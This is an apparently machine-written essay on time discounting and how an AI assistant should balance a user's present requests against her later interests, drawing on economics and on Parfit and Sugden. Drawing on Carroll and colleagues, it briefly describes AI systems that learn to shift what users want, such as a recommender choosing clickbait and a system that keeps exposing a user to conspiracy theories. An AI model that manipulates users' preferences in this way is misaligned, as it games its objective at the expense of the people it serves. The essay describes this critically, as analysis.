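# How an AI system should weigh a user's future interests against present requests

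## What time weights are and why an AI assistant needs them

An AI assistant that serves one person over months or years makes choices that affect that person at different times. Usually, fulfilling the person's present request also serves their later interests. When the two conflict, the assistant has to weigh one against the other, and if its designers have not decided how it should do this, the weighting will be accidental. Economists have studied trade-offs between present and later benefits since the 1830s, and machine-learning researchers now use much of the same mathematics.

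*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a case that illustrates most of the difficulty. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The assistant must choose between her earlier instructions and her later one.

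One way to decide is to estimate how good each option would be for Alice, tonight and afterwards, and compare the totals. Economists use the word utility for a number that expresses how good things are for a person. Machine-learning researchers use a reward function, which scores each step of behaviour to represent what a person or system wants. Carroll and colleagues describe the usual set-up, in which a system maximises the plain sum of these scores over a fixed number of steps. Using that sum already involves a judgement about time, because it counts every step up to the last in full and ignores whatever happens afterwards.

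Time weights make such a view explicit. A time weight is the factor by which one multiplies a benefit at a given time before adding up the benefits at all times. A discount function d(t) supplies the weight for a benefit t periods from now, with d(0) = 1, so that a benefit today counts in full. If u₀ is the person's utility now, u₁ the utility one period from now and so on, an option is worth

d(0)u₀ + d(1)u₁ + d(2)u₂ + …

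A model that scores options this way is a temporal utility model. Changing the weights can change what the assistant should do, even when the facts about the food stay the same. Suppose Alice's fast food scores +5 tonight and −1 in each of the next ten periods, while the healthy meal scores 0. If every period has a weight of 1, the fast food totals −5 and the assistant should refuse. If each later period has a weight of 0.4 instead, it totals +1 and the assistant should place the order.

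### Three discount functions

Exponential discounting, d(t) = δᵗ, shrinks the weight by the same proportion for each further period. If the discount factor δ is 0.95, a benefit loses about 5% of its weight per period of delay, and this percentage is called the discount rate. Paul Samuelson brought this form into economics in 1937. According to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021), he mainly wanted a procedure for measuring utility, which required looking at choices over time, and he took the discount rate to be constant "for simplicity". Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the field, reports that he also disavowed any connection between the utility in his formula and a person's welfare. Economists nevertheless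 adopted the formula almost at once, both to describe behaviour and to judge public policy.

Hyperbolic discounting uses the weight d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means less patience. The weight falls steeply at first and then flattens. Psychologists and economists proposed it because it fits people's answers to simple questions better than a constant discount rate does. In 1981, Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would be as good to them as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%.

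A third form, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, has the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to model how generations care about each other, and Laibson applied it to individual choice in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). The long-run factor δ works as in exponential discounting. The factor β, which is below 1, reduces the weight of every later time by the same proportion. It therefore expresses present bias, the extra weight a person puts on the present beyond what steady discounting gives.

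The table gives the weights at several delays. The exponential and quasi-hyperbolic rows use the parameters that Laibson plotted, and the hyperbolic row uses k = 1.

| Periods of delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.97) | 1 | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.737 | 0.467 | 0.218 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 1) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.038 | 0.020 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.6, δ = 0.99) | 1 | 0.594 | 0.588 | 0.543 | 0.467 | 0.363 |

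The quasi-hyperbolic weights fall by about 41% in the first period and by 1% in each later period. They equal the exponential weights by period 25 and are higher after that. So a present-biased person can put off a dentist appointment that a steady discounter would keep, even while caring more about the distant future.

Which curve fits people best is less clear than the textbooks suggest. Frederick and colleagues plotted the average discount factor in each study against that study's time horizon and found lower discount rates over longer horizons, as expected. When they dropped the studies with horizons of a year or less, the pattern disappeared. That looks more like a single drop near the present than a smooth hyperbola. They also describe an experiment by Daniel Read with a result that no discount function can produce. People discounted three successive eight-month intervals at about the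 same rate, but discounted the whole two years less than the three intervals combined.

### Time consistency

A plan is time-consistent if a person who prefers it today will still prefer it when the time comes to carry it out, provided nothing else has changed. Many people fail this test. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and also prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. If this person's weights depend only on delay, then after thirty days they will prefer the $100 they originally planned to pass up.

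Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, work through a case with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1. Exercising, one period later, has a reward of −16. Enjoying the results, one period after that, has a reward of 30. Going home is worth 0 and ends the matter. The person discounts hyperbolically with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth

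−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1.

Never joining is worth 0, so she joins. One period later, she has already paid the fee, the exercise is immediate and the benefit is one period away. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is still worth 0, so she goes home. She has learned nothing new and the rewards are the same, so her choice changed only because time passed.

Such a person might act in at least three ways, and Skalse and Abate define a policy for each. A resolute person sticks to the preferences she had at the start, so she joins and exercises. A naïve person makes the best plan at every moment without noticing that she will abandon it, so she pays the fee and goes home, which is the worst outcome by her original preferences. A sophisticated person foresees that she won't exercise and doesn't join. An assistant that carried out each request as it came would give her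 the naïve outcome, buying the membership one day and cancelling the session the next. Alice's first instruction looks like an attempt to get the resolute outcome by arranging in advance for her later request to fail. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, named this strategy precommitment and took his epigraph from the passage of the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses asks his crew to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

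Under exponential discounting, nobody pays the fee and then skips the exercise. A person with a discount factor above about 0.59 joins and exercises, and a person with a lower one never joins. More generally, exponential discounting is the only kind that guarantees a person's preferences won't reverse as time passes. A person choosing today between a benefit x at period t and a larger benefit y one period later prefers x if d(t)x is greater than d(t+1)y. At period t, the same person prefers x if d(0)x is greater than d(1)y. The two preferences agree for all x and y only if d(t+1)/d(t) equals d(1)/d(0) for every t. If δ is that ratio, then since d(0) = 1, the weights must be 1, δ, δ², δ³ and so on. Strotz proved this result for continuous time and called exponential discounting the harmony case.

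His result covers only weights that depend on how far away a benefit is. Weights tied to a calendar date need not cause reversals. If Strotz looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, that reason is as strong in March as in August. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) identifies all the consistent weights when the discount function may change as the agent ages. The agent is consistent exactly when its weights at each age are a rescaled copy of its initial weights, so that the relative importance of any two future dates never changes. An agent that counts every step equally up to a fixed final date is consistent, but one that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is not. In one example, an agent with a two-step horizon is offered a prize that grows a little each time it waits. At every step it plans to collect the prize at the next one,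 so it ends with nothing. The paper also proves that an agent whose weights shift only slightly from step to step can lose only a little, judged by its initial weights.

Frederick and colleagues point out that a person who discounts at one constant rate today and a different constant rate tomorrow discounts exponentially on both days but is still inconsistent from one day to the next. An assistant would be inconsistent in the same way if its developers changed its discount factor between versions, for example in the middle of a savings plan.

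Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, urge programmers who can choose an advanced system's utility function to choose a time-consistent one. They also stress that economists picked the exponential form because it is easy to work with and that rationality does not require it. The advice seems sound, but it only fixes the shape of the weights. Discount factors of 0.5 and 0.99 are equally consistent, and so is a factor of 1, which suits temporal neutrality, the view that the timing of a benefit in a person's life does not in itself affect how much it counts. An assistant with consistent weights may also serve a user whose weights are inconsistent, and in the gym example it will then disagree with her on at least one of the two days.

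### Why a later benefit might count for less

People give later benefits a weight below 1 for several different reasons, and Frederick and colleagues criticize the standard model for combining them all into one parameter. They use "time preference" only for preferring utility sooner over the same utility later, and "time discounting" for caring less about a future consequence for any reason. Four reasons matter most for an assistant.

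Pure time preference is the simplest case, in which a person would rather have the same good thing sooner, even if it is certain to arrive and will be just as good later.

Uncertainty also makes a future benefit worth less today, apart from any impatience, because the benefit may never come. John Rae, who began the study of the subject in 1834, observed that sailors and soldiers are spendthrifts and that people in healthy countries are frugal. A constant risk produces the exponential formula. For example, a perfectly patient agent will still discount by a factor of 0.95 per period if it has a 5% chance of dying in each period and does not care what happens after its death.

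The third reason is that a person who expects to be richer later will get less out of a given sum then. An extra $100 matters more to a student than to the surgeon she becomes. The economist Irving Fisher therefore measured pure time preference only where consumption is equal in both periods. Conversely, someone whose income will halve at retirement has reason to give later money a weight above 1. This reason barely applies to goods whose value doesn't depend on income, such as being free of back pain.

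Finally, the person may expect to want something else by then. A ticket for a concert in five years is worth less to someone whose taste in music changes every two years. Derek Parfit made a related but stronger claim about personal identity. He argued that fewer of a person's present hopes, plans and loves will survive into the further future, so it cannot be irrational to care less about that future, even if the benefits there are just as large. Frederick and colleagues consider this the most compelling argument for positive time preference. They also report that the only study at the time to have looked for such a link in people's behaviour found no relation between how steeply people discounted money and how similar they felt to their past or future selves. The study doesn't refute Parfit, because he was arguing about what is rational, but it does mean that a designer can't treat a steep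 discount rate as a sign that somebody feels detached from their later self.

A designer who merges the four reasons into one number will get wrong answers. Suppose Alice's choices imply a weight of 0.6 on a benefit a year away, entirely because she thinks it has a 60% chance of arriving. If the assistant also forecasts a 60% chance and multiplies the benefit by both its forecast and her weight, it values the benefit at 0.36 and counts the same risk twice. If the assistant can make the benefit certain, perhaps by paying a deposit, the correct weight rises to 1. If the 0.6 came from pure time preference instead, removing the risk would not change the weight.

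Choices about money are an especially poor guide to a person's time weights, because interest rates affect them. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent who can borrow and lend at a given rate will treat a sum now and that sum with interest later as equivalent. At 5%, that means $100 today and $105 in a year, however patient the agent is. People also don't apply a single rate to money. On average, Thaler's respondents were indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, which implies a continuously compounded rate of 139%, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year, which implies 29%. An assistant that estimated its user's discount rate from small purchases and applied it to her pension would be far off.

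One remedy is to set every weight to 1, include risks in the forecast, and include changes in wealth or taste in the estimate of how good the benefit will be when it comes. Lattimore and Hutter discuss a version of this, in which the description of the environment includes both the risks of delay and any preference for early or late rewards. They find it elegant and more flexible than a discount function. However, whoever controls the system loses a simple way to adjust how short-sighted it is. Pure time preference also remains an issue. If Alice simply cares more about this week than next year, her assistant's designers must still decide whether to respect that.

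### Discounting as a technical device

AI systems also use discount factors for mathematical reasons, which have no bearing on how much a later year of someone's life should count. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, an endless stream of rewards would add up to infinity, and infinite totals cannot be compared. A factor below 1 keeps the total finite. For example, one unit of reward per step forever is worth 20 with a factor of 0.95 and 100 with a factor of 0.99. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also requires a finite sum when it extends its theoretical results from exponential weights to other sequences, along with the condition that the weights shrink faster than an exponential sequence.

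The discount factor also affects how hard the learning is. According to *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021), problems with large factors are generally harder to solve, but a policy that is optimal for a small factor can be very poor in terms of long-run reward. When data is scarce, a small factor may even help. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) proved that for several standard learning methods, lowering the factor is equivalent to adding a regularization term, a penalty that discourages the system from fitting limited data too closely. Their experiments suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the amount and distribution of the data.

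An engineer may therefore choose a discount factor of 0.95 because the system trains well with it. A benefit fifty steps away then gets about 8% of the weight of an immediate one. That weight isn't a considered judgment about how much a user's later interests matter, but it can still harm her, because a system that acts on it behaves as if the later benefit were small.

The same goes for the optimization horizon, which is how far ahead a system counts consequences when it is trained or when it chooses. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show a user clickbait, which raises her engagement now but lowers it later as she loses trust in the recommendations. With a horizon of one step, the system always picks clickbait, and with a longer one it stops. But a longer horizon also gives the system time to benefit from changing what the user wants, which may lead it to do so.

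Whatever Alice's assistant does when she asks for the fast food, it acts on some set of weights. The disagreement is about whether to use the weights in her present request, the ones she had when she gave the first instruction, or a steadier set that treats next year much like tonight. It is also about what to weigh, since her enjoyment of the meal, her health and her later verdict on the choice are different quantities, and the assistant may influence that verdict. A further question is who should choose the weights. A company could fix one rate for everyone, although measured patience differs a great deal from person to person, or the assistant could try to learn Alice's own rate. Leaving the choice to Alice runs into a problem Strotz raised when he asked at which date a person's sovereignty over their own affairs should count.

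## The case for following the present request

One answer to Strotz's question is that the person's wishes at the moment of the request should decide. If Alice asks for fast food tonight, the assistant orders it. Such an assistant is a delegate, a representative that acts as the person it represents would act. It does not apply its own weighting of her present interests against her future ones.

Alice may still care a great deal about next year, and if she does, her requests will reflect it. On this view, a request already reflects the user's own weighing of now against later, so an assistant that weighs them again makes one of two mistakes. Suppose Alice asks for the fast food, using the weight of 0.4 from the earlier example. She has subtracted 4 for the harm to her health, and the meal still comes out at +1. If the assistant reads her request as a sign that the meal is worth +1 to her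 and then subtracts the harm again, it gets 1 − 4 = −3 and refuses, having counted the future twice. If it instead gives every period a weight of 1, it gets the earlier total of −5. It has then counted everything once, but it has overruled her by replacing her weights with its own.

Many AI researchers assume something close to this view, namely that a system serving one person should act to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this preference matching and rejects it, partly because it is unclear what matching means once the preferences change or conflict. Following the present request removes the ambiguity by picking the preferences the person has now, but that choice needs a defence.

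### Authority and knowledge

The argument from authority has four steps:

1. When a decision mainly affects one adult, that person is entitled to make it.
2. How much pleasure to give up now for the sake of later health is a decision of this kind.
3. An assistant that refuses or alters a request because of its own time weights makes the decision in the user's place.
4. So the assistant should carry out the request, even if it expects the user to end up worse off.

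A defender of following Alice's request can admit that the fast food is bad for her on balance and still argue that the choice is hers. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) holds that every plausible theory of self-interest gives equal weight to all parts of a person's life and no extra weight to present desires. He adds that we may still think it wrong to override those desires, because doing so infringes the person's autonomy.

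In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, the economist Robert Sugden uses the analogy of a financial adviser. She can tell a thirty-year-old that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without asking whether he will spend it on a world cruise or leave it to a home for stray dogs, because it isn't her job to judge what matters in his life.

Parfit raises the most serious objection to the second step. He argues that a boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later, treats his future self much as he treats other people. Future selves, like future generations, can't vote or defend themselves. Parfit concludes that great imprudence is morally wrong and that others should prevent it, even by coercion. If he is right, some choices about a person's own future are not purely that person's business. But he is writing about great harm that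 people impose on themselves for no good reason, which doesn't describe ordering one takeaway meal. He also grants that people learn from their mistakes and that outsiders find it hard to tell which choices are mistakes. So the user's authority probably covers ordinary requests and weakens as the harm becomes grave. It also matters how much a refusal limits what the user can do. If an assistant won't order a burger, Alice can still phone the restaurant, but a refusal by an assistant that controls her payments comes much closer to coercion.

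The argument from knowledge is that a user's request can reflect facts the assistant doesn't know. Alice may have skipped lunch, or be eating with a friend she hasn't seen for years. She has a better idea than any outsider of how much she will enjoy the meal. Her request reflects all this, which the assistant's scores for the meal may leave out. Thoma (2020) counts such epistemic humility about other people's interests among the liberal credentials of orthodox welfare economics, which traditionally takes people's own choices as its guide.

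This argument is the weaker of the two, because it depends on who knows more. An assistant with access to Alice's medical records and several years of her messages may know some things about her life better than she does. What only Alice knows is also as good a reason to ask her a question as to obey her. A single request is a noisy sign of what somebody wants. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, reports that when people face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes, they choose differently about a quarter of the time. The argument therefore supports only a presumption in favour of the request, which is strong for tastes and weak for matters like drug interactions.

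### Parfit's present-aim theory

Alice's defenders can use the present-aim theory to argue that she is rational to want the food, not only that she has the authority to order it. On this theory, what a person has most reason to do depends on what they want or value at the time of acting. Parfit distinguishes three versions. In the instrumental version, reasons depend on the person's actual present desires. In the deliberative version, they depend on the desires the person would have now if they knew the facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. The critical version adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and provide no reasons, and that others may be rationally required.

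On the rival self-interest theory, each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for themselves, with every part of their life counting equally. To test this theory, Parfit imagines Proximus, a man who cares more about the near future simply because it is nearer. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and doesn't regret his bias. He often postpones a pain even though he knows the delay will make it worse.

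The natural objection is that a pain hurts no less because it comes later. In *Rationality and Time* (1984), Parfit calls this by far the best objection to the bias, but he argues that a self-interest theorist cannot use it. Such a theorist allows people to care more about their own pain than about a stranger's, even though the stranger's pain hurts just as much. Proximus may then ask why people can't also care more about a pain because it comes sooner.

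Most people also care whether pain is in the past or the future. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unsure whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most of us would hope to have had the ten hours, even though that means more pain overall. Anyone who finds that hope reasonable has to give up the principle that timing never matters, and needs another reason to criticise Proximus.

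Both cases rest on a structural objection to the self-interest theory, which lets a person favour "I" over everyone else but forbids them to favour "now" over other times. Parfit argues that a theory should treat the two words alike. He borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If he must give equal weight to his present and future values, he has to serve ideals that he now finds worthless, which Parfit considers clearly irrational. An assistant that quietly steered this man's money towards future security and status would be making the same mistake on his behalf.

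The present-aim theory differs from a discount factor of zero. Suppose that someone's agony will end for good in a minute, but they can press a button that stops it at once and brings it back shortly afterwards for fifty years. Parfit calls it absurd to say that they should press the button because it improves the present moment. People's present aims normally include not suffering for the next fifty years.

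This gives the assistant's designers only limited support. The theory is about what Alice has reason to do, and they need a further premise to conclude that her assistant should serve those reasons. The critical version is also compatible with temporal neutrality. Parfit says that one could add a requirement to care equally about all the parts of one's life, which would make Proximus irrational. One can also treat "I" and "now" alike by being either partial about both or neutral about both, and Rabinowicz (2016) points out that Parfit himself chose to be neutral. Parfit's argument makes it defensible to resist neutrality between times within a single life, but it doesn't refute neutrality.

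### Sugden against correcting people's choices

People often ask for things without weighing the pros and cons. Alice, for example, may simply have asked for something she saw in an advertisement. In such cases, many behavioural economists would try to work out what she would have chosen with full information, attention and self-control, and help her towards that. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the best-known advocates of this approach, want to make people better off by their own standards.

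Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) disputes the idea that people have true preferences hidden behind their mistakes. As Sugden restates it, this approach treats a person as an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences inside an error-prone psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this inner agent would reason its way to those preferences. People's sense of what matters in life may shift with context as much as their choices do. A review of the book on an LSE blog describes someone who cares more about health after seeing alarming statistics and more about chocolate at the supermarket. On Sugden's view, neither preference is the genuine one.

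One of Sugden's examples concerns time weights. The economist Douglas Bernheim and his colleagues asked people what an investment was worth to them today. They described it either by the sum it would eventually pay or by the equivalent compound rate of return. When people who misunderstood compound interest gave two different answers, the researchers treated the answer based on the final sum as correct. Sugden objects that the sum and the rate are like two languages for the same cash flow. The correction assumes that people retrieve an inner rate of time preference and apply it to the payout, which he finds psychologically implausible for anyone untrained in finance. If he is right, Alice may have no true discount rate for an assistant to restore. But his objection goes too far in one respect. Someone who can't compound doesn't know that $100 at 5% a year becomes about $432 after thirty years,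 and would probably like to know before deciding.

Sugden argues that getting what they want can matter to people even when their wants are unstable. He describes going into a shop on a hot day and seeing a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks. He is thirsty but normally dislikes sweet drinks, so he hesitates before buying one. If the shop had put the drinks on a lower shelf, he would have walked past. He still values being able to satisfy such a desire when he has it, and this judgement remains stable when he reflects on it, even though the desire does not.

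A defender of following requests can argue that if Alice weighed the future, the assistant shouldn't weigh it again, and if she didn't, there may be no truer weighing to put in place of her request. But wants that depend on shelf height are easy to produce. Sugden is mainly concerned with markets and public policy, and in a competitive market no single seller controls everything a shopper sees. A personal assistant comes closer to such control because it may decide which restaurants to list first and how to describe them, so it could create the requests it then follows.

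### When two sincere requests conflict

Alice's first instruction was an attempt at precommitment, often called a Ulysses request. If the assistant refuses tonight, it overrules what she wants now, but if it orders the food, it overrules what she wanted when she asked for help. Ordering the food also makes such requests useless, because they are meant to hold after the user changes her mind.

The usual reply is that the later request takes priority. Parfit imagines a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later contrary order, but then tells them to retreat. The troops should retreat. Similarly, most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise made to them. Parfit allows an exception when something clouds the person's judgement. A friend who has promised never to give him cigarettes may refuse when he begs for one, because he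 is begging out of addiction. The exception is sensible, but it weakens the view considerably, because somebody must decide whether hunger is clouding Alice's judgement. If the assistant decides, it is again assessing her requests instead of following them.

He also describes a case in which nobody's judgement is clouded. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century, who will inherit large estates, signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age, he asks. She may feel that she made her promise to a young man who no longer exists, so nobody can release her from it. That is plausible when someone has lost the ideals of their youth, but much less so when someone wanted salad on Monday and wants a burger on Thursday.

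In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden would rather people did not ask to have their future choices restricted. His ideal is a "responsible agent", who regards her future preferences as her own, whatever they turn out to be. She may resolve to eat well and keep her resolution, but she doesn't want others to remove her options. He concedes that some people want outside constraints, for example against addictive products, and that a theory based on what people can agree to must take account of this. Replying to his critics, he also describes his doubts about how often people recognise self-control problems in themselves as perhaps too casual. This concession matters more given the evidence, discussed later, that many people want to bind themselves.

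Always following the earlier request would be no better. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps serving those preferences, it will encourage the same patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A more workable approach is for the assistant to ask users who give a binding instruction how they may cancel it. Alice might choose a wait of 24 hours. The assistant would then be following her terms, but it would sometimes refuse what she currently wants, so its designers would have to give up the simple rule of always following the latest request.

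### Missing facts and open-ended tasks

A request may also rest on a mistake. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma chooses a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. It contains pears, and if she had looked, she would have taken the red box of apples. Even Sugden accepts that correcting this sort of error may be unobjectionable. Correcting it is also consistent with the deliberative version of the present-aim theory, which considers what Norma would want if she knew the facts.

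Defenders of the view can reply that the assistant should inform the user and then comply. If Alice orders a burger that reacts badly with her medicine, the assistant tells her so and places the order if she still wants it. Sugden similarly argues that a public policy should correct people's errors only if they accept that they are prone to them. Most consumers would admit that they don't read the small print in insurance contracts, so they might welcome a regulator that makes the important clauses prominent. Sunstein justifies fuel economy rules on the grounds that car buyers neglect fuel costs, but Sugden doubts that buyers would admit to this. By the same standard, an assistant can't treat Alice's insistence on the burger as proof that she didn't understand the warning.

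However, information can also change how people weigh the future against the present. If alarming statistics make someone care more about health for a while, an assistant that cited heart disease figures whenever a user ordered a burger would be indirectly imposing its own view of how much the future should count. It should probably mention a relevant fact once, plainly, and only if the user is unlikely to know it.

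Open-ended tasks are harder for this view because they give the assistant no specific request to follow. If Alice says "look after my savings", every plan trades some years of her life against others. The assistant can ask her, apply priorities she has stated elsewhere, or show her several plans that differ in how much she would give up now. But it can't ask about everything, and the remaining choices need a default. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose assistant should be guided by the ideal of a good assistant instead of by the user's preferences. That ideal would supply a default, but someone, perhaps a developer writing the assistant's rules, would first have to decide how a good assistant treats the future.

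On this view, designers should let the assistant apply time weights only when the user states them, for example by asking it to count each later year 5% less than the one before, or when her instructions leave a gap. If it fills a gap, it should tell her what it assumed so that she can change it. In all other cases, it carries out the request after telling her any fact she seems to lack.

Rewarding such a system for satisfying as many of the user's wishes as possible over time, each judged by what the user wants at that moment, can teach it to change what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates further exposure at +100. If the system plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy under this objective is to expose him every time. An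 assistant that follows present requests should do what Bob asks today, without trying to change him so that his later requests are easier to satisfy.

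## The case for giving later interests more weight than the user does

An assistant that follows present requests also acts on any impatience in them. Temporal neutralists think this impatience is a mistake and that interests should count equally whenever they occur. Many welfare economists object only to the user's present bias and accept her steady discounting. In the quasi-hyperbolic formula, a neutralist sets both β (present bias) and δ (steady discounting) to 1, while these economists set β to 1 and keep the user's own δ.

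### The argument from arbitrariness

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, traces criticism of impatience to Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates compares choosing between near and distant pleasures to weighing them on a balance. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that "a smaller present good is not to be preferred to a greater future good", and John Rawls adopted Sidgwick's principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Neutralists, who share this view, object only to pure time preference (valuing a good less merely because it comes later), not to discounting for risk.

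Meghan Sullivan defends the view at book length in *Time Biases* (2018). According to Campbell's (2019) review, one of her two main principles is that prudentially rational people's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences, which are differences that give them no reason to prefer one thing to another. Sullivan argues that coming sooner is one such difference.

Podgorski tests the argument on a stranger preference. Garfield minds pain on Mondays more than equal pain on other days, so he would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than with anaesthetic next Monday. Most people would say Garfield is making a mistake, and the obvious explanation is that the day of the week gives him no reason to mind a pain less. Anyone who accepts this explanation has to say why "it comes later" is a better reason than "it comes on a Tuesday".

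However, the explanation conflicts with several popular theories. David Hume thought that basic desires need no reasons. On other theories, desires create reasons. If a person's good consists in getting what she wants, then Garfield's dislike of Monday pain makes Tuesday pain better for him, and his preference is no longer arbitrary. Designers who define a user's good as the satisfaction of her preferences face the same problem. If Alice wants her pleasures early, then by that definition getting them early is better for her. To criticise her impatience as arbitrary, they would have to measure something else, such as her health or how she feels.

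Neutralists also need an answer to Parfit's hospital case, in which most people would rather have had ten hours of surgery yesterday than face one hour later today. In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan (2015) argue that nobody can consistently condemn a bias towards the near future while accepting a bias towards the future over the past. They reject both biases, so on their view the patient should hope that the shorter operation is still to come.

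Sullivan supports this with a case about pleasure. Suppose someone gives past pleasures no weight and can have ten units of pleasure now or one unit later. If she takes the ten, they will soon be over and she will wish she had the one to look forward to. If she waits for the one, she will never regret it. Sullivan thinks it is permissible to prefer an option you know you will never regret to one you know you will, so this person could reasonably turn down ten units for one, which is absurd. The case counts against ignoring the past completely, but it doesn't show that past and future pains must count equally.

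### Worse by her own lights

Sullivan's other principle is that a rational person always prefers that the rest of her life go as well as possible. Someone who takes a small benefit today over a larger one next year gets a life with less good in it. According to *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, neutralists object that if you choose this way, you end up with less pleasure "by your own lights".

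The charge assumes that Alice measures her life by its unweighted total. She could agree that waiting would bring her more pleasure overall and still care when the pleasure comes. Podgorski points out that people can rationally care about things besides their own well-being, such as making beautiful art. If so, a neutralist needs a separate reason why caring about timing is not equally permissible, and the only one offered is that timing is arbitrary. The appeal to a better life therefore adds little to the argument from arbitrariness.

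Some impatient people, though, make choices that leave them worse off by every standard they ever hold. In Podgorski's example, someone discounts pleasure tomorrow by 50% relative to today, and pleasure the day after by a further 33%. She is due six units of pleasure on Tuesday. On Monday, she pays a small fee to swap them for ten units on Wednesday, because 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is more than six. On Tuesday, the ten units are a day away and worth only 5 to her, so she pays a second fee to swap back to the immediate six. She ends up with what she started with, minus two fees, and on either day she would have preferred to skip both trades.

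Two replies weaken this argument as a proof that she is irrational. First, she would have kept the ten units if she had become more patient by Tuesday, so her Monday discounting does not by itself cause the loss. Second, Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden object that she never controls both decisions at once. This second reply is less convincing when one assistant handles both trades, because the assistant can tell her before she pays anything that the second trade will undo the first.

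Procrastination has the same structure and is far more common. Suppose going to the dentist would cause Alice 10 units of discomfort this month, and the discomfort grows by 5% with each month she waits, while the benefit stays the same. She gives everything after this month a weight of 0.9. Next month's 10.5 units therefore feel like 9.45, which is less than 10, so she puts the visit off, expecting to go next month. Next month she makes the same comparison and puts it off again. After a year, the visit would cause about 18 units of discomfort. Even with her bias, she would have rejected a year's delay at the start, because 0.9 × 18 is about 16, which is more than 10.

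*Doing It Now or Later* (1999), by the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, proves a general version of this result. When the cost is immediate, even a tiny present bias can cause severe losses for people who do not foresee their own delays, but it causes only a tiny loss for people who do.

Neither the trader nor the procrastinator discounts exponentially. Someone who discounts at a steady 5% a year won't pay to undo her own trades, however much future pleasure she gives up. So the most persuasive form of the argument about a worse life counts against present bias (β) but not against steady discounting (δ).

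### The long-run criterion

Economists who want to remove β and keep δ usually judge a person's choices by her long-run utility. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) defines this as her utility seen from an earlier date, when everything at stake was still in the future. From that date, β multiplies every benefit equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking of her options and can be set to 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin conjecture that economists will come to see long-run utility as the best single measure of welfare for people whose preferences change over time.

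They also give a reason to think that most everyday impatience is present bias. If Johnny discounts exponentially and cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow, his weight on a day a year from now is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026. That means he cares about forty times as much about today as about that day, and nobody does. Even a rate of 0.1% a day, which leaves a more reasonable weight of 0.69 after one year, leaves only about 0.03 after ten. Noticeable impatience from one day to the next therefore has to come almost entirely from β.

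The long-run criterion and temporal neutrality give the same recommendations when δ is 1, which O'Donoghue and Rabin assumed for simplicity in their 1999 model. When δ is lower, the two criteria can recommend different acts. Suppose Alice gets a bonus and can spend it on a holiday now, on treatment that will ease her back pain next year, or on her pension. Her β is 0.6 and her δ is 0.95 a year. The table shows the utility of each benefit at the time it arrives, already accounting for risk and changes in wealth. The pension's whole benefit arrives in twenty years.

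| Option | Benefit | Alice's β and δ | δ alone | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday now | 10 | **10.0** | 10.0 | 10 |
| Back treatment, benefit in 1 year | 14 | 8.0 | **13.3** | 14 |
| Pension, benefit in 20 years | 30 | 6.5 | 10.8 | **30** |

Alice asks for the holiday. An assistant that used the long-run criterion would favour the treatment, and a neutral one would favour the pension.

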